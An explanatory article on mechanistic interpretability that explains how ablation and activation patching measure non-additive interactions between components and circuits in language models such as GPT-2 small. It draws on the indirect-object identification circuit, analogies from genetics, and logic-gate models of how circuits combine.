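# Using ablation to measure non-additive interaction between circuits in neural networks

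## Circuits, ablation and the indirect-object task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. One of its basic experiments is ablation, in which a researcher switches off part of the network, runs the network again on the same input and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the part mattered for that input. By repeating this many times, researchers have drawn partial diagrams of how language models carry out some simple tasks. They call the groups of parts that work together in these diagrams circuits.

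Most ablations remove one part at a time. When a researcher removes two parts together, the damage can be larger or smaller than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The size of this gap, called the interaction, is evidence of how the parts depend on each other. Knowing how a language model passes information from one layer to the next helps explain why a gap would occur.

### The residual stream

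Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a raw score (a logit) for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it.

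The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. For layer i the bookkeeping is simple:

stream after layer i = stream before layer i + outputs of the attention heads in layer i + output of the MLP in layer i

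Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information into the current position from the heavily weighted ones, which it is said to "attend" to. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

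Each head and MLP layer therefore adds its output to a single sum. Interactions arise because later layers apply nonlinear functions to that sum. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP layer outputs 0 until its input passes 1, and above that outputs the excess. Two earlier heads each add 1 to its input, so it receives 2 and outputs 1. Removing either head reduces the input to 1 and the output to 0, a drop of 1. Removing both reduces the input to 0, but the output is still 0, so the drop is again 1. The separate drops add up to 2 while the joint drop is only 1, even though the heads' contributions to the input were additive.

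Real models have several nonlinear steps of this sort. GPT-2's neurons follow a smoother curve than the one above, attention weights depend nonlinearly on the stream, and layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) encountered the consequences in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* when they tried to measure how much individual heads contribute to a model's use of earlier text. In models built only from attention layers, the logits are a sum of terms from the heads, up to a rescaling, and ablation is a principled way to measure each head's share as long as the attention weights stay fixed. Once a model has MLP layers, the effect of ablation depends in a complicated way on which heads are missing. For example, an MLP layer might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with one.

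### Components, circuits and interventions

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is a component, and researchers write it as 9.9, counting layers and heads from zero. An MLP layer is also a component, and so is a single neuron if the researcher works at that level. The number of components depends heavily on the choice of level. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP layers, and the same models have roughly 229,000 to 350,000 MLP neurons.

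A circuit is a set of components and their connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. One of the smallest known examples has two heads and continues repeated phrases. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position. The later one, an induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed the current token last time, and raises that token's logit. Given "Mr Dursley ... Mr", the pair makes "Dursley" more likely.

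Researchers in this field usually measure how well a model performs a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "Mary" is right and scores 14, and "John" scores 10, the logit difference is 4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure over the alternatives when the results differ. It is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and it is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Its known weakness is that it also rises when the wrong answer merely becomes less likely.

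Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the task, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. For instance, a researcher might ablate head 9.9 while the model processes a sentence about Mary and John, and measure how far the logit difference falls. That fall is the ablation effect, so a positive effect means that the ablation made the model worse at the task. The effect can depend on the replacement, which can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over some set of prompts (mean ablation), or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation).

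Activation patching is the more general technique of copying a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of an MLP layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of that layer's own, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that the layer handles the landmark rather than, say, English grammar.

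Patching can go in either direction. Noising, which is the same operation as resample ablation, puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, as in the Colosseum example. It tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, such as the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run, to see whether "Rome" comes back. It tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and a component can look important in one and irrelevant in the other.

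### Where the practice comes from

Removing a part to find out what it does is a much older idea than neural networks. Neurologists have long inferred the function of a brain region from patients with an injury to it, and experimenters make lesions in animals for the same purpose. Geneticists "knock out" a gene and look at what goes wrong in the organism. Olsson and colleagues make both comparisons, and call head ablation loosely similar to a gene knockout. "Knockout" is now a common synonym for ablation in work on transformers.

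Ablation caught on in transformer research because a simpler method, reading attention weights, had proved unreliable. Attention weights are easy to plot, and early studies assumed that a model relied on the tokens it weighted heavily. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how several groups undermined this assumption in 2019 by showing that deleting heavily weighted tokens often had little effect on the prediction, while deleting lightly weighted ones sometimes had severe effects. In the same year, Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed very little. Voita and colleagues pruned about four fifths of the heads they studied in a translation model with almost no loss in translation quality.

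A head can look useless because another head does the same thing, in which case removing either one alone changes little. Small effects from removing single heads therefore don't show that most heads are useless. Olsson and colleagues, whose study includes more than 50,000 head ablations, caution about their own results that an ablation measures the marginal effect of removing one head from an otherwise intact model, which can hide the importance of heads with similar functions. Biologists face the same problem with genes that have a duplicate.

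### Indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit in a language model belongs to GPT-2 small and performs a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the relevant incorrect one is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, the model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the incorrect one 99.3% of the time.

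A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the 144 heads implement roughly this procedure, and they sort those heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
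| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
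| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but push their logits down |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are missing, then take over much of their role |

Wang and colleagues found most of these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a component sends to one chosen destination but not its influence on other heads. They took the replacement activations from prompts built on the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no correct answer. When they patched the direct path from each head to the logits, three heads in the late layers caused a large fall in the logit difference (the name movers)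 and two caused a large rise (the negative name movers). They then looked for earlier heads that determined where the name movers attend, and found the S-inhibition heads. Repeating this step once more led them to the heads that detect the repeated name.

The roles in the table rest on more than ablation. Wang and colleagues also checked that the name movers copy names in general. When they fed each head the representation of a name, that name was among the five tokens its output most favoured more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads is thinner, and Wang and colleagues list several checks that they did not have time to run. They also could not explain why the model has negative name movers, though they speculate that these heads make its predictions less confident and so reduce the loss when it is wrong.

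Researchers still use the indirect-object task partly because it is convenient, even though GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and the task is easy for people. *Interpretability in the Wild* supplies the prompts and code, and the answer is a single token. As *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, a researcher can also vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way and compare the results with a large existing literature. Researchers also use the task to study newer models; Li and Subramani include it in their tests of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

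The indirect-object identification (IOI) circuit is useful for studying interactions mainly because Wang and colleagues knocked out heads together as well as one at a time. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for what was compensating and found the backup name movers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note that most later work scores components one at a time and keeps those with the highest scores, which takes much less compute but tends to miss heads like these. They consider the IOI circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Researchers can test a new way of measuring interactions on GPT-2 small by checking whether it recovers relationships that group knockouts have already revealed.

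The circuit is an imperfect ground truth. When every head outside it is ablated, the remaining 26 still achieve 87% of the full model's logit difference. But if the circuit were complete, removing some of its heads should have about the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is present. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that violate this condition. With some of these sets removed, the logit differences of the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, close to the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. The account also covers a narrow range of sentences. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary a second time ("Mary had a good day") made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time.

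The MLP layers are the other big gap, and they are the clearest example of what single ablations miss. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues knocked out each of GPT-2 small's MLP layers separately. The model still did the task well after losing any one of them except the first. When they knocked out all eleven later layers together, it could not do the task at all. The single ablations alone would have suggested that none of these eleven layers matters much. They also cannot distinguish layers that compensate for one another from layers that each contribute a little, where the model fails only once enough of those contributions are gone. How much of a joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, and how much appears only when the components are removed together?

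## How non-additive interaction is defined and calculated

Separating the two parts of a joint effect requires four runs of the model on the same input: one intact, one with component A ablated, one with component B ablated, and one with both ablated. The interaction is calculated from the four scores with simple arithmetic.

### The four-run design

Write Y for the output score, such as the logit difference, and put in brackets whatever the researcher has ablated. The ablation effect of A is then Δ(A) = Y(intact) − Y(A), and the joint effect is Δ(A,B) = Y(intact) − Y(A,B). The interaction is the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate ones:

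I(A,B) = Δ(A,B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Suppose the four runs give these scores:

| Run | Logit difference | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.0 | – |
| A ablated | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B ablated | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Both ablated | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The separate effects add up to 0.9 and the joint effect is 3.0, so the interaction is 2.1. The pair is superadditive, meaning that ablating both components together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A pair with a negative interaction is subadditive.

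The same number has a second interpretation. Writing the formula in terms of the raw scores and regrouping gives:

I(A,B) = [Y(A) − Y(A,B)] − [Y(intact) − Y(B)]

The first bracket is the effect of ablating B when A is already ablated, 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. The second is the effect of ablating B in the intact model, 0.4. The interaction is therefore the change in B's effect when A is ablated, which is again 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1. The formula is symmetric, so ablating B also increases A's effect by 2.1, from 0.5 to 2.6. Because of this symmetry, the interaction cannot show which component depends on the other.

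Geneticists call this contrast epistasis. The word originally described one mutation masking the effect of another, but *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* gives the broader modern meaning, that a mutation's effect depends on the genetic context. The experiment has the same design, with four variants of a gene or protein: the normal one, each single mutant and the double mutant. In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) caution that a researcher must first decide what it would mean for two mutations to act independently. Independent effects on binding energy are expected to add for physical reasons, but many other measurements have no such natural scale. Researchers who choose between logits, probabilities and losses face the same problem.

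Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, apply the term epistasis to neural networks. In one of their models, DNABERT-2, which predicts hidden stretches of DNA, they zeroed rows of the weight matrix that produces an MLP layer's output. Each row controls one coordinate of what the layer adds to the residual stream. They measured the rise in the model's loss (its prediction error), so a positive effect again means damage. Removing one row raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction was 2.0118.

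They also found that the sign can differ between pairs in the same layer. In the text model SmolLM2-1.7B, they tested three rows of one MLP layer in pairs, and measured the damage as a percentage increase in loss:

| Rows ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

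In the last pair, ablating row 161 alone raises the loss by 287.2%, but ablating row 749 as well brings it almost back to normal. A bug that failed to restore the weights between runs could produce the same pattern, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical values. They do not propose a mechanism for this effect.

A and B can also be whole circuits. *ObserverBench (2026)*, which tests predictions of how interventions will change a model's output, defines the ablation effect for each prompt and each set of heads removed together, and the four-run formula applies to such sets unchanged. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit as one set and GPT-2 small's other 118 heads as another. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44, and ablating both together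 lowered it by 3.68, so the interaction is about −2.5. The other heads raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

### Three or more components

A third component doubles the number of runs to eight. The table below extends the earlier example with a component C.

| Ablated | Logit difference | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
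| Nothing | 4.0 | – |
| A | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A and C | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| A, B and C | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Tested in pairs, C does not seem to interact with anything. Its joint effect with A is 0.7, exactly 0.5 + 0.2, and its joint effect with B is 0.6, exactly 0.4 + 0.2. But the three single effects and the one nonzero pair interaction add up to 3.2, while removing all three components costs 4.0. The missing 0.8 is a third-order interaction:

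I(A,B,C) = Δ(A,B,C) − Δ(A,B) − Δ(A,C) − Δ(B,C) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C)

The same procedure works for any number of components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write it in its general form, the Möbius decomposition. The joint effect of a set M is the sum of one term for every non-empty subset T of M:

Δ(M) = sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of M

I(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × Δ(S) over all subsets S of T

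|T| is the number of components in T, and Δ of the empty set is zero. For a single component, I(T) is the ordinary ablation effect, and for a pair it is the four-run formula. For a larger set, I(T) is what remains of the set's joint effect after subtracting the terms for all its smaller subsets, so the terms always add up to the total. With n components there are 2ⁿ runs and 2ⁿ − 1 terms, or about 67 million of each for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

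The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for any network and any score and explains nothing by itself. It is a useful summary only if most of the terms are small. They can be large, as Poelwijk and colleagues found when they reanalysed measurements of four mutations in a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium ions through a cell membrane. The average size was 6.94 for the single effects, 7.91 for the pair terms and 11.08 for the third-order terms. The fourth-order term was the largest, at 19.07, and a study that stopped at pairs would have missed it.

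Tzanakakis and colleagues tested how much pair terms improve predictions of ablation damage in DNABERT-2. They ablated many combinations of ten rows and fitted two statistical models to the results. The additive model gave each row a fixed contribution, and the pairwise model added a term for each of the 45 pairs. On combinations held out from the fitting, the additive model explained 58% of the variance in damage and the pairwise model explained 79%. The remaining 21% may include higher-order interactions as well as errors in the fit.

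### How a pair's interaction depends on the rest of the model

Higher-order terms also show how much a pair's interaction depends on what else is intact. In the three-component example, suppose C is already gone. The baseline is now 3.8. Removing A costs 0.5, removing B costs 0.4 and removing both costs 3.8, so the interaction between A and B is 2.9 instead of 2.1. The difference, 0.8, is the third-order term. In symbols:

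I(A,B with C ablated) = I(A,B) + I(A,B,C)

An interaction measured in an intact model therefore need not hold in one that has already been altered. Poelwijk and colleagues give a biological example with two mutations, one in a protein and one in the molecule it binds. In the normal protein, their interaction is −2.33 kilocalories per mole. In a protein with a certain third mutation, it shrinks to about −0.67 because the third-order term is 1.67. Poelwijk and colleagues recommend averaging a pair's interaction over such backgrounds, which here gives −1.50, if the aim is to describe how the mutations behave in general. An interaction measured from one reference state describes only that state, and ablation studies nearly always use the intact model as the reference.

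When A and B are circuits, I(A,B) is the sum of every interaction term that includes at least one component from each. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a single component's effect after a set is removed equals the sum of the interaction terms, of every order, that link the component to that set. The same subtraction works for two circuits because, in the Möbius sum for Δ(A,B), the terms wholly inside A add up to Δ(A) and those wholly inside B add up to Δ(B). For the three name movers and eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, 7 × 255 = 1,785 terms include components from both circuits. Four runs measure the total of these terms but not their individual values.

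### Sign conventions

Many researchers define interaction by what a model gains from having components present, instead of what it loses when they are gone. This reverses the sign for pairs. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, describe the usual practice in explainable AI, which is to read a positive score as synergy (components achieving more together than separately) and a negative one as redundancy. In the worked example, the components-present score is the value with both components, minus the value with only A, minus the value with only B, plus the value with neither:

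4.0 − 3.6 − 3.5 + 1.0 = −2.1

These are the same four runs, and the result is −I(A,B). Two components that can each do the other's job therefore get scores of opposite sign under the two conventions. If everything else in the model is held the same, pair and fourth-order terms change sign, while single effects and third-order terms do not.

The sign can also reverse when a higher score is worse, as with loss. Tzanakakis and colleagues subtract the intact loss from the ablated loss, so damage stays positive. Subtracting in the other order would flip the sign of every term. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use both sign conventions in the same paper. Their "cross-interaction" between two components has the same sign as I, but their interaction inside the patch of a single component has the opposite sign.

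Some quantities cannot be converted. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy (2026)* measures how much information the outputs of attention heads share, without ablating anything. Its pair terms equal mutual information, which is never negative. The paper treats both positive pair terms and negative third-order terms as redundancy.

| Quantity | Sign for two components that can replace each other | To obtain I(A,B) |
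|---|---|---|
| Pair term in Gong and colleagues, epistasis in Tzanakakis and colleagues, cross-interaction in Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Positive | No change |
| Components-present score in Aghilar and colleagues | Negative | Multiply by −1, with the rest of the model in the same state |
| Single-patch interaction in Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Negative | Multiply by −1, taking B to be everything that bypasses the patched component |
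| Intact loss minus ablated loss | Negative | Multiply by −1 |
| Mutual information in *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* | Positive | No conversion |

### Averaging over inputs

The definitions above apply to one input at a time, but researchers usually report averages over many prompts. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023) describe two averaged versions in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*. They treat the model as a function f(x, y), where x and y can be parts of the input or the outputs of two components, and ablate by resampling from other examples.

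The first version is the generalized covariance, the two-variable case of what they call a generalized cumulant:

K(X,Y) = average of f with x and y from the same example − average of f with x and y drawn separately

If f(x, y) = xy, K is the covariance of x and y. In general, K measures how much the average output depends on x and y occurring together. It is also the counterpart of I with the components present. If a researcher ablates x and y using independent draws, the average of I over the data is exactly −K.

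The second version, the generalized Wick product, applies to a particular input. Start with the output on that input. Subtract the model's average output, then the contribution of this x at a typical y, then the contribution of this y at a typical x. The remainder is the interaction. For f(x, y) = xy it comes to:

(x − mean of x) × (y − mean of y) − covariance of x and y

Suppose the output is xy, where x and y are independent and each is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 1 and their covariance is 0, so the average output is 1. When x = 2 and y = 2, the output is 4. The average, x and y each contribute 1, which leaves an interaction of 1. When x = 2 and y = 0, the output is 0. The average and x still contribute 1 each, but y contributes −1. These sum to 1, so the interaction is −1.

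Suppose instead that x and y always match, so that the only inputs are (0, 0) and (2, 2). The generalized covariance rises to 1, because the average output is 2 when x and y come from the same example and 1 when they do not. The Wick product is 0 on both inputs, since neither combination is more extreme than expected from the data. MacLeod and colleagues prove that the Wick product always averages to zero over the data, so a zero average is not evidence that a model is additive.

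In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is implicitly assuming they are zero. The terms of the decomposition have to add up to the model's output, so explaining that output with single-component effects alone sets every other term to zero.

### Three meanings of "no interaction"

A claim that two components do not interact could mean that their interaction is zero on average, zero on every input, or zero at every order. Each of these requires different evidence.

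An average of zero does not rule out interaction. When x and y are independent in the xy example, I(x,y) is −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half, so it averages zero even though the variables interact on every input. Researchers can check for this cancellation by calculating I separately for each prompt and reporting the spread. Vaidvanathan and colleagues made a related check on the IOI circuit and found that ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of 1,000 individual prompts.

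Higher-order interactions can exist even when pair interactions are zero on every input. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether a long sentence is in French. Replacing one or two words with English words barely changes its answer, so the single effects and pair interactions are all close to zero. Replacing every word changes the answer completely, but a test that replaces at most two words at a time would not detect this.

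The measured interaction also depends on the reference state. Aghilar and colleagues study a function of three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any of the inputs with random bits makes the output random, with an expected squared error of 1/2 however many inputs are replaced. The pair interactions are zero when measured from a state in which all three inputs are random, because restoring one or two inputs does not reduce the error. When measured from the intact state, the single and joint effects are all 1/2, so every pair has an interaction of −1/2. Both results are correct, because the intact state also has a third-order term of +1/2, which cancels the pair interaction once the third input is replaced.

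A researcher can rule out interaction at every order only by finding that every interaction term is zero on every input. Testing a whole group at once takes much less computation but proves less. MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a set of similar heads together and comparing the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each head separately. If the two differ, at least some of the heads interact, but the test doesn't identify which. If they match, there may be no interactions, or positive and negative interactions may have cancelled out.

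## What the sign of an interaction reveals about two circuits

The sign of an interaction doesn't by itself show how two circuits are related, because several arrangements can produce the same sign. A positive interaction is often taken to mean that the circuits are redundant, and a negative one that one circuit depends on the other. This is correct for the simplest arrangements. If either circuit can do a job alone, removing one does little damage and removing both does a lot, so the interaction is positive. If one circuit needs the other's output, removing either breaks the pathway and removing the second as well makes no further difference, so the interaction is negative.

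### Four simple arrangements

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits in terms of three logic gates. In an OR gate, a component stays active if any of its inputs does; in an AND gate, it needs all of them; and in an ADDER gate, it sums them. To illustrate, they built a one-layer transformer with two heads, A and B. An unablated head outputs 1, except that B outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate.

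The table shows the score in each of the four runs. The last row adds a serial chain, in which A's output is B's only input and only B affects the score.

| Arrangement | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER gate | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

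The AND gate and the serial chain have identical scores in every run, even though the heads in the AND gate work in parallel. No calculation based on these four scores can therefore distinguish them. Path patching can distinguish them because patching only the connection from A to B breaks the chain but has no effect on the AND gate, which has no such connection. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for a similar problem, determining whether a component affects the output directly or only through another component.

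### Harmful components

The arrangements above contain only helpful components. Suppose instead that head A adds 4 to the logit difference, and head H reads A's output and cancels half of it. The intact score is 2. Ablating A lowers it to 0 and ablating H raises it to 4, so the separate effects are 2 and −2, which sum to 0. Ablating both gives a score of 0, a joint effect of 2, so the interaction is +2. A and H are not redundant, since neither can replace the other. The interaction is positive because H depends on A and H's contribution is harmful.

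A harmful component can also produce a negative interaction. Suppose H would subtract 2 from the score, but a third head, G, blocks this effect.

| Arrangement | Intact | A or G ablated | H ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H cancels half of A's output | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| G blocks H | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

In the second row, ablating G causes damage that ablating H repairs. Tzanakakis and colleagues measured a similar pattern in SmolLM2, where removing one row of weights almost cancelled the damage from removing another.

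These cases are realistic. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer, and Kadem and Zheng describe other studies in which removing a head improved performance. They add that a head may look redundant only because another head is suppressing it. One clue to such cases is a negative separate effect, which means the component was doing harm in the intact model. Another is a joint effect smaller than one of the separate effects, which means one ablation is undoing some of the damage from the other. This cannot happen in any of the three gates or the serial chain.

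### What noising and denoising miss

Researchers rarely test all pairs of components, so the single-component experiment they choose affects which arrangements they find. Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising one component at a time can miss OR gates, while denoising one at a time can miss AND gates. In an OR gate, noising A (giving it a corrupted activation in a clean run) has no effect because B is still clean, and vice versa, so both look unimportant. Denoising starts with both corrupted, and restoring either one restores the output. In an AND gate, noising either input breaks the behaviour, but restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

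| Arrangement | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | No effect | Restores the output |
| AND gate | Breaks the output | No effect |
| ADDER gate | Partly lowers the output | Partly restores the output |
| Serial chain | Breaks the output | Restores the output |

Denoising therefore separates a pure serial chain from an AND gate. If a researcher restores A in a chain, B reads the clean value and passes it on. Pure chains are probably uncommon in transformers, though, because a later head or neuron usually reads from many sources. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't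 help without the word "Peace".

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues use these blind spots to classify edges, which are connections from one component to another. They find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare them:

- An edge found only by noising is an AND edge.
- An edge found only by denoising is an OR edge.
- An edge found by both is an ADDER edge.

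This roughly doubles the work of finding a circuit, whereas testing every combination of edges would be impractical. The classes do not correspond exactly to the sign of the interaction. The links of a serial chain count as ADDER edges because both methods find them, even though the interaction between the components is negative. There is also no gate for a head that cancels another head's output.

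Chen and colleagues added the method to three existing programs for finding circuits. One of them, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those that have little effect. With noising alone, it finds only one edge of a two-edge OR gate. Whichever edge it tests first seems unimportant, so ACDC removes it, and the other edge then becomes essential. EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep, also finds only one, and its starting values determine which. EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients with all the other edges in place, and it finds neither.

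To check their classes, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They then measured the change in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The one-edge results partly follow from how they chose the edges, because noising selects edges whose removal matters. The two-edge results are better evidence because the selection did not involve removing pairs.

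The combined method also found more complete circuits. On the indirect-object task and two others (completing a range of years and choosing between "herself" and "themselves"), removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. At 5,000 edges on the indirect-object task, the combined method reduced the average number of edges that differed between runs by about 127 for ACDC and 510 for EdgePruning. But the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output on their own. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

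They also compared the gates ACDC found with the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to each head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles; for example, a name mover needed input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This supports the usual interpretation of OR gates as redundancy, at least in this circuit.

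The frequency of each gate is harder to establish. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, EdgePruning found far more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges, and EAP found relatively few OR edges. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to how each program selects edges, so the proportions are weak evidence about the model. A more consistent finding is that ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

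The classification also depends on the sizes of the two circuits, which Chen and colleagues call the misalignment problem. Suppose the noising circuit has 100 edges. If the denoising circuit has only 60, some ADDER edges will be missing from it and look like AND edges. If it has 140, extra ADDER edges will look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues varied the size over this range and found that the error was acceptable when the two circuits were about equal, so they assume equal sizes throughout. This assumption partly determines the result, because two circuits with the same number of edges must also have equal numbers of AND and OR edges, whatever the model is doing.

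### Mueller's two arguments about missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces such blind spots to the counterfactual theory of causation, which interpretability researchers take for granted. Under this theory, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. An ablation applies this test to a component.

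The first argument concerns overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that are each sufficient:

1. Researchers usually count a component as a cause only if changing it alone changes the output.
2. When two components are each sufficient for the output, changing either one alone makes no difference.
3. Neural networks contain many components with similar effects. An MLP layer has many neurons acting at once, and researchers can often prune a model without much loss of performance.
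4. One-at-a-time experiments therefore miss some causes, and it is unclear how many or which kinds.

In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw alone. This is an OR gate with an interaction of +1.

Mueller distinguishes simultaneous causes from preemption, where one cause stops another from having its effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. Backup heads are the known example in language models. They are easier to find than simultaneous causes because ablating the known heads exposes them.

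The second argument is that causal dependence does not always carry along a chain:

1. In a circuit diagram, A may affect B and B may affect the output.
2. It is natural to infer that the output depends on A.
3. This can be false. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.
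4. The inference is safe under certain conditions. One sufficient set, due to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, is that A can produce every possible value of B and that every path from A to the output passes through B. Neural networks will rarely meet these conditions, since many neurons influence B and many paths go around it.
5. A researcher therefore cannot infer an effect on the output from a chain of links, or rule a component out of the mechanism because ablating it leaves the output unchanged.

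Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but no features feeding into it, because the method kept only features with a measurable effect on the output. Mueller reran the analysis with the feature's own activation as the target and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. However, keeping every such local link can quickly make the circuit too large to interpret.

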